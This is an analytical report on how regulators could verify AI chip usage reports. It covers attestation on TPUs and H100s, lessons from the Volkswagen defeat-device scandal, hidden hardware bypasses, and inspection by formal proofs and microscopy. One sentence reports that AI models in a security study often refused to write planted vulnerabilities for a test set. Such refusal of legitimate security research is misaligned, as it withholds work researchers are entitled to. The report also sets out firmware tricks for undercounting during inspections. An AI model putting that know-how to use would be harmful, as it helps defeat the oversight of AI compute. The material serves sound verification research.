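Intel's service is optional. For *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security firm CENSUS tested machines in Google's cloud that combined Intel processors with Nvidia H100s. Its engineers could download Intel's certificates and check the reports themselves. This takes more work than using Intel's service but leaves one fewer party to trust.

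They still had to trust Intel as the chip designer. Intel puts two root keys into each processor. It keeps a copy of the first in a hardware security module and, according to CENSUS, never stores the second. The processor uses the second to derive the key that signs its reports, so Intel shouldn't be able to work out that signing key. But Intel controls the key that certifies the signing key, so it could certify one of its own instead. Any designer that certifies its own chips' keys could do the same, which is another reason for someone other than Google to certify the device keys in TPUs.

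CENSUS also tried to rebuild the Intel software involved. It compiled the program that signs the reports from source and got a matching hash. Intel had published no way to do the same for the module that isolates the customer's machine from the rest of the server, so outsiders had to take the hash in the report on trust.

Nvidia's GPUs produce their own reports, and Nvidia runs a service that checks them. An H100's report covers the firmware on the GPU but not the driver, which runs on the main processor, loads that firmware and controls the GPU. A malicious driver could interfere with the GPU's secure connection without changing the GPU's report, so the customer needs the processor's report as well.

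Intel's combined check of the processor and GPU reports did not work on Google's cloud at the time, so the engineers linked the reports by hand. The server put the hash of its own connection certificate into the processor's report, then delivered the GPU's result over a connection that used the same certificate. This showed that both results came through the same machine. A regulator collecting reports from TPUs and their host processors would need a similar link. Otherwise Google could pair a genuine report from a host in Iowa with a report from a TPU somewhere else.

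Small companies can now build this kind of check into an ordinary app. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journaling app whose AI model can run on Microsoft's cloud. Before sending anything, the app on the user's device checks signed evidence from the AMD processor and the Nvidia GPU, and it sends nothing if any check fails. The reference values are part of the app's open-source code, so the company can't change them without visibly releasing a new version to everyone. A regulator could publish its reference values for TPU firmware in the same way, which would make it hard to add a false one unnoticed.

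### Apple on Google's machines

Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud comes closest to the division of roles that a regulator would want. Google owns and runs the machines, but Apple decides which software they may run for its service, and Apple's devices accept only software it has approved. Apple has also promised to publish all the binaries. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), the two companies built an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders could inspect it. The service launched as a preview, and Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

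Apple also requires attestation from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors, for any component that could leak user data if compromised. The machines contain Google's Titan chip, an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs. If Google used Titan to sign a false statement about such a component, Apple's devices would reject it unless another vendor's hardware also attested to it.

Apple had bargaining power because it could take its business elsewhere. A regulator would need a law or a treaty to get the same terms for the TPUs Google itself uses.

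Applying the two-vendor rule to TPUs would require a second company's root of trust beside each one. The new TPU 8tx partly does this. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips, to secure*, its AMD host processor checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. But if the TPU's identity rests on a key that Google provisioned, AMD's check confirms only that Google recognizes the TPU. TechRadar also notes that important security details remain unpublished, so it is too early to say how independent AMD's check is.

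### When the operator owns the building

Researchers with physical access to commercial processors have extracted the keys that sign the processors' attestations. A company that owns the data center has indefinite physical access to every machine and employs the guards who would otherwise stop an attacker. With an extracted key, it could forge a report that Intel, Apple or a regulator would accept as genuine, so independent checking would not prevent this attack.

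The attack is more useful for stealing data than for hiding how much the chips are used. One extracted key might be enough to set up a fake server that many customers would trust with their messages. But if each TPU has its own device key and the regulator expects a separate report from each, Google could falsify only one chip's hours with each extracted key. To hide half the work done by the 50,000 TPUs in Iowa, it would need about 25,000 keys. If each took a technician a day to extract, that would be a year's work for about 100 people. An operation of that size would be hard to keep secret, though better tools could reduce the number of people needed.

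Google would have no reason to physically attack its own chips if it had kept copies of the keys at the factory or could certify new ones whenever it wanted. Physical attacks become its best option only after outsiders have secured the provisioning room, the list of genuine chips and the firmware. The regulator would then need some control over the building too, such as seals on the racks or cameras that Google can't switch off.

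## What the diesel emissions scandal shows about self-testing

No AI developer yet sends a regulator signed reports of its chips' use, so there is no record of how honest such reports would be. But carmakers have long had to pass official emissions tests, and Volkswagen cheated on them for years. Volkswagen controlled the software that produced the results, as Google would for reports from TPUs in its own buildings.

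### A test the car could recognize

Before selling a car model in the United States, a carmaker must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model meets federal emissions limits. The scandal concerned the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and asthma attacks. In the official test, the car stays in place while its wheels turn on a set of rollers, called a dynamometer, and it follows a published speed profile. The main US profile lasts 1,877 seconds, about 31 minutes, and covers 11.04 miles. Because the profile is public, anyone can repeat the test and check the result, but an engineer can also program a car to recognize the test.

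US law calls such a program a defeat device. Engine computers legitimately adjust emission controls to suit the temperature, speed and load, and the law calls a mechanism that does this an auxiliary emission control device. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) quotes the federal definition, under which the mechanism is a defeat device if it makes emission controls less effective in conditions that a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. The definition makes exceptions for conditions that the official test substantially covers, protecting the vehicle from damage or accident, starting the engine, and emergency vehicles.

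Carmakers also have to describe and justify these mechanisms when they apply for certification. In a November 2015 letter about Volkswagen's 3.0-liter diesels, the California Air Resources Board (CARB, 2015) said the company had "neither described nor justified" a defeat device in its applications, so its certificates would not cover any car that had one. A company that means to cheat will leave the device out of its application. The duty to disclose gave regulators an offense that was easy to prove afterwards, but it didn't help them find the device.

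Volkswagen's engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the US market in 2006. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realized they could not meet the stricter NOx limit with a car that enough Americans would buy, and decided to cheat. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine cuts NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. According to a New York State complaint that Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, when the standard required 120,000.

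The engine software therefore had a test mode and a road mode. At start-up it entered test mode if the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil were within wide ranges, as they usually were. It then kept comparing the distance traveled with the time elapsed. For each official test, the software stored an upper and a lower curve of distance against time, and by 2009 some versions stored seven pairs of curves. Once the car had been outside every pair, the software switched to road mode and weakened the emission controls. A driver who covered ten miles in the first ten minutes would be far outside the curves for the main US test, which covers eleven miles in half an hour.

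Volkswagen's software kept the car in test mode by default and switched to road mode only when the driving ruled out a test, because a car that switched during a test would fail it. Staying in test mode on an ordinary trip only made the car run more cleanly than the company intended.

### Three cars on the road

A small study exposed the gap. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nongovernmental research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure exhaust from diesel cars on American roads. The university had experience with this because six makers of heavy diesel engines, after settling with the US government in 1998, had hired it to develop a mobile system for measuring exhaust.

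Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) put portable instruments in three diesel cars, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove them over set routes in varied conditions. West Virginia University received about $69,387 for the work, according to Thiruvengadam (2019). WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the standard allowed and the other 5 to 20 times as much. The limit for the Jetta was 0.07 grams per mile, according to EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations*. A car at 35 times that limit would emit about 2.5 grams per mile, twice what the EPA allowed diesel cars in the mid-1990s.

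These measurements showed a problem but not its cause. CARB and the EPA ran their own tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees blamed innocent mechanical faults while its engineers improved the device. Parts of the exhaust system had been failing, apparently because cars spent too long in test mode. The engineers therefore made cars start in road mode and added a check on the steering wheel to recognize the dynamometer sooner. Volkswagen installed these changes in existing cars through a software update, which it presented to regulators and customers as a fix for durability and emissions.

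Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation. On September 18, the EPA issued a notice of violation covering roughly 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015. Their NOx emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the standard, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The US total later rose to about 590,000 cars. Volkswagen admitted putting the software in 11 million cars worldwide.

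The EPA already had the authority to look for such a device on the road. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013) let it test any vehicle under conditions drivers would reasonably meet in normal use. But the first warning came from a study by outsiders. A regulator with a legal right to inspect Google's TPUs would also need the budget to inspect them and would have to do so regularly.

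### Searching 926 firmware files

Contag and colleagues wanted to find defeat devices without driving any cars. They studied an engine computer made by Bosch, a parts supplier to Volkswagen, Fiat and other carmakers. Bosch wrote the software, and each carmaker adapted it by setting values such as the test curves.

CurveDiff, a program that searches engine firmware for defeat devices, looks for code that reads two different curves at the same elapsed time and then tests whether another value, such as distance, falls between the two results. When it finds such code, it compares the curves with the official emissions tests. It found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 firmware files. In at least 268 of these, the firmware's check could alter how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated, and in 247 the carmaker's settings made it do so.

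The 406 files are 44% of the sample, but the share of cars with the device may be different, because the researchers used whatever files they could get from car enthusiasts who modify engines and from a Volkswagen website for repair shops. Some of the 406 date from 2016, after the confession, though finding the code doesn't prove that it was active in those cars.

CurveDiff also finds only one style of cheating. The researchers found another by hand in the Fiat 500X, whose exhaust system traps NOx and has to purge it regularly. The software purged less often once the engine had run for 1,600 seconds, about the length of an official test. Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. That may have been true in a narrow sense, because the software only timed how long the engine had run.

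### What changed after the notice

A week after the notice, CARB warned all carmakers that it would immediately start testing for defeat devices. By early November it had found evidence of one in Volkswagen's 3.0-liter diesels. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, describes how the West Virginia team later tested five Fiat Chrysler diesels both on a dynamometer and on the road.

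Volkswagen's settlement with the EPA required it to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable instruments that had revealed its cheating, and to hire an independent monitor. Volkswagen could propose three candidates, but the Justice Department could reject them and ask for others. That would be a better way to choose an auditor for Google's chips than letting Google pick one, as it did for Private AI Compute.

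Europe had started developing a road test before the scandal. ICCT (2014) compiled measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 kilometers, and most of the European data came from members of a working group that was preparing the test for the European Commission. New car models in the EU have had to pass a road test since 2017. A road test is much harder for a car's software to recognize than a laboratory test because traffic, weather and hills make every trip different.

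In July 2026, the High Court decided the first stage of *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), which covers claims by about 1.6 million people in Britain over older cars. The judge considered 20 sample cars from five manufacturers and rejected most of the allegations. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, counts three cars with prohibited devices, one from Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën. The claimants' lawyers want to appeal. According to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026), other carmakers have long argued that their case is fundamentally different from Volkswagen's because emission controls may legitimately work differently in different conditions.

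The judgment depended largely on how lawmakers had written the rule. Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test limits outside the test, so dirty exhaust on the road was not enough to break the law. The claimants had to show that a device sensed the test and was meant to make emission controls work better during it. If a law on chip reporting required an accurate count at all times, a regulator would have to prove only that the count was wrong, not what Google's engineers had intended.

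### A chip that reports its own hours

Self-attestation is a weaker check than the emissions test was. The laboratory measured the exhaust directly, so Volkswagen had to build a car that could run cleanly for half an hour. If the regulator only collects signed reports, Google's chips never face such a test, and Google can have them undercount all the time, reporting 306 hours instead of 612.

Once inspectors began testing, Google would need something like a defeat device to undercount without being caught. Suppose the inspectors chose a few TPUs, ran a known program on them for an hour, and compared the chips' counts with their own. Firmware with a timer like Fiat's could pass this test. It would count correctly for the first two hours after each start, then count only every second hour. If the example chip ran its 612 hours in five stretches, it would count 10 hours correctly and half of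 the other 602, for a reported total of 311.

Longer inspections would defeat this timer, but the firmware could tell inspections from real use in other ways. A large training run links thousands of chips for weeks, and no inspector could afford to imitate one. The firmware could count correctly by default and undercount only when connected to thousands of other chips, just as Volkswagen's cars stayed clean until they were driven in a way that ruled out a test. Inspectors would do better to check real jobs unannounced. For that, they need a separate measure of how hard the chips are working, such as their electricity use.

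The second condition, that the tested party controls the code, holds at least as strongly for TPUs. Google signs their firmware, while Volkswagen relied on a supplier for its software. But Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that the supplier, Bosch, had created the defeat devices that Volkswagen and Fiat then enabled. IAV, an engineering firm that also helped design Volkswagen's cheating software, agreed to a $35 million criminal penalty, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*. If Google hired another company to write the hour counter, a regulator would have little reason to trust the counter more.

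The Volkswagen code also shows what inspectors could miss in Google's source code. Bosch's documents called the test detector a "customer-specific acoustic condition", a name that suggests engine noise. The same code could be harmless or illegal depending on the numbers the carmaker entered, and in one group of files from 2013 the curves were switched off. Inspectors would therefore need every configuration file as well as the code.

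Even complete files might not be enough in court, because the High Court concluded that desktop analysis without test data would usually be insufficient to prove that a device weakened emission controls. It also found the test data hard to interpret. This suggests that chip inspectors should plan from the start to compare the firmware with physical measurements. In the car case, a second measurement was legally possible all along, and the device went unnoticed for many years because nobody made one. Signed reports from Google's chips would have the same weakness unless the regulator also collected evidence that Google did not produce.

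### Getting hold of a sample

The comparison with cars fails on access. Anyone can buy or rent a Jetta and measure its emissions without telling Volkswagen. Cars of the same model run the same software, so tests of two Volkswagens were enough to cast doubt on hundreds of thousands. Repair shops also need the firmware, which is partly why Contag and colleagues could get so much of it. Google's customers can rent time on a TPU through its cloud, but they can't take the chip to a laboratory, and no independent repair shops need its firmware.

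Google now ships TPUs to other companies' data centers, which makes independent testing somewhat easier. If Meta or Anthropic agreed, an inspector could put a power meter on a rack of TPUs, run known work for several weeks, and see whether the chips' counts matched. The inspector could also record the hash of their firmware and ask Google to show that its TPUs in Iowa ran the same version. If the customer could copy the firmware itself, researchers could search it for code that treats some sites or jobs differently.

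But customers who depend on Google for more chips may not want to help investigate it, and their contracts might forbid such tests, so the regulator would probably need legal power to demand access. Google could also give customers firmware that counts correctly and keep another version for itself. Or it could use one version everywhere that detected a customer's site from its network and counted correctly only there. Testing a customer's TPU would therefore provide weaker evidence than testing a rented Jetta did, because the car's software could not detect that the driver worked for a university.

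A random sample of the chips bound for Iowa would be better evidence about the hardware. Suppose Google wanted to hide 10% of the site's work. If all 50,000 chips did the same amount of work, at least 5,000 would have to underreport it, even if each of those reported no work. An inspector could pick 29 chips at random as they left the assembly contractor and take them to an outside laboratory. The chance of missing every underreporting chip would be 0.9²⁹, about 5%.

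The laboratory would still have to recognize a rigged chip, which is difficult if the designer hid the bypass in the circuit. Testing the sample also wouldn't reveal firmware that Google installed later. But losing 29 chips would barely affect a site of that size, and Google couldn't prepare for the inspection by choosing which ones to hand over.

### Whether a large developer would risk it

Volkswagen cheated despite having a great deal to lose. Google might too, even though cheating would arguably be foolish for a company with valuable customers, government contracts and thousands of engineers who might talk. Volkswagen has paid over €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, and a grand jury indicted six of its executives and employees.

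Those penalties may well deter others, but Volkswagen's managers did not know about them in 2006. One precedent they could have looked up was General Motors, which paid an $11 million fine and recalled Cadillacs it had sold in the early 1990s. Those cars polluted more when the air conditioning was on, and regulators tested cars with it off. Google's managers can look to Volkswagen, a much more frightening example, which supports the reply.

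A large fine deters a company only if it expects to get caught. If Google would lose €32 billion if caught but thought the chance of discovery was one in twenty, the expected cost would be €1.6 billion, which might look acceptable beside the value of leading in AI. With self-attestation alone, the chance could be even lower. Other evidence, such as the foundry's count of chips, would make discovery more likely and the same fine more effective.

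Insiders at Volkswagen did object. The BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal* describes a dispute over the device in which a manager decided to continue and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. A similar dispute the following year ended the same way, and supervisors later told engineers to destroy documents. Prosecutors described a conspiracy that lasted nearly ten years. Google's staff might be quicker to speak out, but a regulator can't count on that, especially if only a few people need to know what a firmware change does.

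Cheating on chip reports is in one respect more tempting than cheating on emissions tests. Volkswagen had to keep its secret for as long as it sold the cars, but a developer might need to hide only a single training run lasting a few months. Volkswagen stalled regulators for more than 18 months after outsiders had published the evidence. In that time, a developer could finish training a model and put it to use, and a later fine would not remove the model's capabilities.

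The reply is weakest for a treaty between rival states. The US government punished a German company for breaking American law. If the United States itself wanted more computing than a treaty allowed, it might ask Google to undercount and promise not to prosecute. The threat of American fines would then give China little reassurance.

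## Finding a bypass that the designer built in on purpose

A designed-in bypass is a way around a governance feature that the chip's own designer built in on purpose. For example, a circuit could skip every second hour of use, so that 612 hours reached the firmware as 306. Another circuit might let the chip run without a valid operating license. Trustworthy firmware and uncopied keys would not rule out either circuit, so an inspector who takes 29 of Google's TPUs to a laboratory still has to be able to recognize a rigged chip.

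Researchers call malicious circuitry a hardware Trojan. They usually study cases where a company designs a chip and sends the plans to someone else's factory, where an attacker might change them. The usual defense is to compare the finished chip with the original design. But if Google put the bypass in the design itself, the chip would match the design and the comparison would not reveal the bypass.

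### When the verifier suspects the designer

Baker and colleagues set out what else goes wrong when the verifier can't trust the designer.

| What designers normally supply | How a dishonest designer could misuse it | What Baker and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Keep copies, or sign firmware that undercounts | Generate keys securely and be able to revoke the designer's signing key |
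| The design | Include a bypass | Check that the chip matches the design, and that the design has no bypass |
| Reference values | Approve the hash of bad firmware | Produce the values jointly |
| Performance figures | Understate the chip's speed | Compare it with known chips, or work out its speed from microscope images |
| Firmware that reports its own hash | Report a false hash | Scan the memory that holds the firmware |

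They think these problems may be solvable, but they list matching a scanned chip to its design as an open research problem.

To produce reference values jointly, Google and the verifier would simulate an honest start-up on a machine that hides each side's secrets from the other, and record the resulting hashes. But if that machine ran on Google's chips, the verifier would be relying on one Google product to check another.

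The last row of the table concerns the first code to run, which no other code checks. Inspectors could strip a chip down to the memory that holds this code and read it with a microscope. They might need to do this only for this code, because if it contained no bypass, it would check the code that runs after it.

### A chip that is faster than its data sheet

Understating a chip's speed would be a simple way to cheat, because every reported hour could be true. Suppose Google declared a top speed of 500 trillion operations a second for a TPU that could do 1,000 trillion. A verifier who knew only that the chip had run for 612 hours in November would calculate a maximum of 612 × 3,600 × 5 × 10¹⁴, or about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations, which is half of what the chip could have done.

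A verifier can do a rough check by running the same job on the suspect chip and on one whose speed is known. But firmware that detected the test could slow the chip down while it ran, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions during lab tests.

Baker and colleagues also describe a more precise check. Inspectors examine microscope images of the chip's circuits to work out how many operations it can do per clock tick. They also measure the clock speed, for example from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. A chip with 250,000 arithmetic units, each doing two operations per tick at a billion ticks a second, can do at most 500 trillion operations a second. If the images show 500,000 such units, a declared figure of 500 trillion is false. Google could slow the clock while inspectors were watching, so inspectors would also need to measure it during real work.

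Google's sales of TPUs make this lie harder to maintain. Customers such as Meta and Anthropic can measure the speed of the chips they pay for, and Google has an incentive to advertise high figures to them. To keep lying, Google would have to reserve a faster version for itself, and the foundry would know about it.

### Reading the design

Someone outside Google has to see a chip's design to find a bypass in it. Engineers write the chip's logic in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code. Software turns this code into a netlist (a list of logic gates and their connections) and then into a layout (the shapes the factory prints on the chip). The code is the easiest of the three for people to read.

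Chip companies guard these files closely. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may do less harm than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already stolen many leading AI chip designs. That argument is unlikely to persuade Google's lawyers. Google might more readily agree to disclose only the block that runs the governance feature, or to build that block from an open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra.

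Open designs still contain many mistakes. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin et al., 2026) used AI agents to search Caliptra, OpenTitan and a related firmware project for security bugs. Some agents read the source files and reported suspected bugs, another tried to reject each report, and another wrote tests to trigger the remaining bugs. The projects' maintainers confirmed that 64 of the findings were real and previously unknown. Five of them were in OpenTitan's hardware design, where the search covered 23,500 lines of code and cost $146.

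That is a low price for an inspection, but the agents missed many bugs. MacDonald and colleagues tested them on 34 known bugs in Caliptra's firmware. The agents found 10 using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash model and 17 using Gemini 4 Argon. With Flash, they initially spotted 18 but wrongly dismissed eight of them during review. Five runs of a search on other Caliptra firmware found 25 distinct issues, but 16 of those turned up in only one run, so a verifier should run such a search many times and with several models.

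These were accidental bugs, and a deliberate bypass might be harder to find. The agents relied on a written account of each project's security rules and a summary of code that looks odd but is intentional. In tests on Caliptra's firmware, all 24 bugs they reported with Flash were real, but only 76% were real when they worked without the security rules. If Google wrote these documents for a TPU, it could describe its bypass as odd but intentional code. The verifier should therefore write its own account of what the block is supposed to do, and make Google explain anything that doesn't fit.

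Planted flaws would test these tools better. MacDonald and colleagues propose a set of them, but in early experiments the AI models often refused to write new vulnerabilities.

Other software looks for malicious logic directly. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) describes a program that searches a netlist without a clean version to compare it with. On 60 circuits from a 2025 contest, the program flagged all 40 that contained a Trojan and cleared 19 of the 20 that did not, taking less than a minute in total. This is the right kind of test for a suspect designer, because the malicious logic was in the design from the start. But the contest used only ten types of Trojan, all published in advance, and the researchers wrote rules to recognize them. A designer who knew the rules would avoid those types.

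### Proving that a small block obeys its rules

Testing can't rule out a bypass that is triggered by a secret signal. If the signal is a single 64-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, and trying a billion a second would take up to 585 years. Formal verification covers all the possibilities at once. Engineers write a rule the circuit must always satisfy, and a program called a formal engine tries to prove that no sequence of inputs can violate it.

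For a usage meter, one rule might be that the count always equals the number of operations the chip has finished. The engine first checks that the rule holds when the chip starts. It then checks that if the rule holds at one tick of the clock, it also holds at the next. If both checks pass, the rule holds for as long as the chip runs.

The second check can fail even for a correct circuit, because the engine also covers states that the chip can never reach. Engineers then add helper rules that exclude those states, and the engine has to prove those rules too. Without the right helper rules, the engine may prove only that nothing goes wrong in, for example, the first hundred ticks, so a failure on the next tick would still be possible.

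Finding helpers can take experienced engineers months. In *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*, Ding, Bai and colleagues (2026), from UCLA and Nvidia, used AI agents to find them. They tested their system on 587 rules from 13 families of chip designs. It proved 80.5% of the rules on average across the families, compared with 36.4% for the next best method. It proved all 104 rules for a commercial design of 68,400 lines and all nine for OpenTitan, though those nine came from just two small tasks. On the commercial designs, a standard engine checked the finished proofs in a median of 7.3 minutes, while the same engine working alone had found no proof after 12 hours.

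This is probably the most useful advance of 2026 for a verifier. The 9,000-gate circuit that checks licenses in Petrie's design looks small enough for a complete proof. The verifier also doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the helpers, because the engine rejects false ones, so Google could write them itself. A regulator could refuse to approve any chip whose design came without a full set of proofs.

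*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) recommends the same division of work, in which language models propose rules and helpers and formal engines check them. A rival state might not trust the engine, which is a complicated and usually commercial program. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a way to check the answers of such programs without trusting the programs or the AI agents involved. So far the method is for security software, but a treaty body would want an equivalent for chips.

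People still have to choose the rules. Ding and colleagues left this to human experts and did not try to find bugs. A meter could satisfy the rule about its count while the chip leaked its device key through a debugging pin. To prevent that, the verifier would need another rule, for example that valid signatures are the only output of the block that may depend on the key. Proofs of this kind also cover only the digital logic, not analog parts, such as the source of random noise, or attacks that disturb the chip's voltage.

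### Checking that the layout matches the design

Even a proven design gives no protection if Google sends the foundry a different one. The verifier therefore has to check that the layout the foundry used matches the code the verifier has read.

The verifier could rerun the design software and compare the results, just as it would rebuild firmware from source. Baker and colleagues warn that this software may produce a different layout each time, and that designing a modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Alternatively, the verifier could extract the circuit from the layout and check that the circuit does the same thing as the code. Chip companies already run similar checks to catch their own mistakes. The verifier would also have to check the layout for extra analog parts, which comparing the logic alone could miss.

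The foundry could also give the verifier a hash of the layout file it received from Google, and the verifier could compare this with the hash of the file Google disclosed. A mismatch would reveal a substitution without anyone opening a chip. But the foundry might collude with Google or make an unauthorized change itself, so inspectors would still want to examine some finished chips.

### What the microscopes found

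The best public test of such an examination is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four real chips with their layouts. They ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the bottom layer, which contains the standard cells (small ready-made circuits that each do a simple logical job). They photographed this layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare each cell with the one in the layout.

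Each chip had ten differences for the software to find. The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so one of them secretly altered the design files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, 2023). The chip sizes in the table refer to generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean finer features.

| Chip generation | Cells | Differences found | False alarms | Imaging time |
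|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The software found 37 of the 40 differences. The three it missed were cells on the 28-nanometer chip that someone had replaced with a different type. Some false alarms came from dirt, and on that chip a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

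Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout had no backdoors, so their results don't show whether anyone could spot a bypass present in both the layout and the chip. But their test, which used altered files, closely resembled a situation that a verifier of Google's fleet would face. Google might show inspectors a clean layout and manufacture something else, and comparing the chips with the layout could expose that.

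Microscopes and design review are therefore most useful together. Reviewers may find the bypass if Google discloses its real layout, and microscope images of the chip may not match the layout if Google discloses a false one. With only one of these checks, Google could hide the bypass.

The test was easier than an inspection of TPUs would be. The researchers placed the differences at random, whereas a dishonest designer would choose changes that were hard to see. They examined only the bottom layer, not the wiring above it. Their chips were also much older and smaller than those that now train AI models. Photographing the 28-nanometer chip took about 37 hours per square millimeter. At that rate, one microscope would need almost three and a half years to photograph one layer of an Nvidia H100, which covers about 814 square millimeters. The H100's finer features would probably make the work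 even slower.

A small security block is much easier to inspect. If it covered one square millimeter, the same microscope could photograph its bottom layer in a day and a half. A block of 10,000 cells would produce two or three false alarms at the 28-nanometer rate, few enough for a person to check each one.

Better equipment would not find everything. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalyzed the same images with an improved method that missed none of the original differences. But by their measure, the 28-nanometer technology had five pairs of cells that do different jobs and look identical in the images, and the 90- and 40-nanometer technologies had one such pair each. More sensitive imaging might distinguish the cells in some of these pairs, though the researchers expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip.

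They recommend keeping lookalike cells out of sensitive circuits, which should have little effect on chip area or speed. A verifier could make this a condition of approving the security block. Inspectors would then reject a block that contained either cell of a lookalike pair, without having to work out which one it was.

### How many chips to open

Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a fraction *p* of the chips are altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For a 95% chance, inspectors need a sample of about 3/*p*, which is 300 chips if 1% are altered and 3,000 if 0.1% are.

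The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every altered chip they open. If they recognized only 70%, they would need to open about 427 chips instead of 300 to have a 95% chance of catching one. Opening more chips makes up for random failures, such as dust on a particular chip. But if inspectors miss a change because two cells look identical, they will miss it in every chip, however many they open.

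Photographing a one-square-millimeter block in each of 300 chips would take about 11,000 hours, or a little over six weeks with ten microscopes.

But this sampling addresses an unlikely way for Google to cheat. Altering 1% of the 50,000 TPUs in Iowa would hide only about 1% of the site's work. The foundry prints circuits using masks, patterned plates that it reuses for every wafer. To put a bypass in just a few hundred chips, Google would need a second set of masks, which the foundry would have on record. Putting the bypass on the main masks would be simpler, and every TPU would then have it.

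If the designer put the bypass on the masks, every chip would contain it, so opening 299 more chips after the first would add nothing. Inspectors would do better to examine a few chips very thoroughly. Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, so that microscopes can work on all the layers at once. A chip with 100 layers would take 100 copies. They also suggest using microscopes with many electron beams. Using separate copies suits a bypass on the masks because every copy has the same circuit. It is less suitable for finding a few altered chips, since inspectors would see only one layer of each.

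Random samples are still useful for checking anything Google can change after the chips are printed. For example, Google can burn the fuses differently in each chip, and a fuse setting might turn off a protection that the masks included. Electrical tests or signed reports can reveal many of these settings without destroying the chip, so much larger samples are practical.

### An open block inside a closed chip

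Suppose Google put an OpenTitan block in every TPU, published the proofs, and let inspectors confirm with a microscope that the block matched its design. A meter in that block would still depend on signals from the rest of the TPU to show when an operation had finished. If some of the arithmetic units sent no signal, the block would correctly count the signals it received, but the total would be too low.

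Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not properly connected to the functions it is supposed to control. Reviewing the root of trust alone would not reveal this.

In a case study of another open design, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used AI tools to examine the block of an open-source Nvidia accelerator that receives configuration requests and passes them on. In simulation, the block passed on 30 of 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. Hasan and colleagues do not claim that every chip with the design is vulnerable, because another part of a finished chip might make the check first. An inspector would have to look beyond the block to find out.

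For Google's TPUs, the inspector would need to trace every connection between the open block and the rest of the chip, and confirm that no work could bypass the block. Google would have to disclose more of the design to allow this. The check would be easiest if the block had only a few connections and controlled something the chip can't work without. Petrie and Aarne note that spreading security hardware throughout a chip can make it harder to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit. They suggest keeping the security processor in a separate block whose design its makers can publish.

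Another proposal is to move the check to where data enters and leaves the chip, so that the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip's internal circuits. The security processor could be part of the network interface. A TPU could still do hidden work on its own, but the chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, and that data would have to pass through the interface. Google could add a second connection around it, but inspectors would have a better chance of finding an extra cable or a trace on a circuit board than a hidden wire inside the chip.

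An open block is therefore worth requiring, but it can't rule out a deliberate bypass while Google controls everything around it. A separate interface that all the chip's traffic must cross would give a verifier better grounds for trust, even if the TPU's design remained secret.

### If inspectors find a bypass

A bypass in the circuit may be impossible to remove. Google might be able to block some uses of it with new firmware, but the bypass would remain in every chip made from the same masks. Baker and colleagues list three other options, which are to revoke the affected keys, stop using the chips, or verify by some other method.

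Replacing the chips would be extremely expensive and take years. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Google's TPUs have almost as much computing power as those H100s. Google presumably pays far less per unit of computing for its own chips, but the bill would still be enormous. Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in security processors would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work on them.

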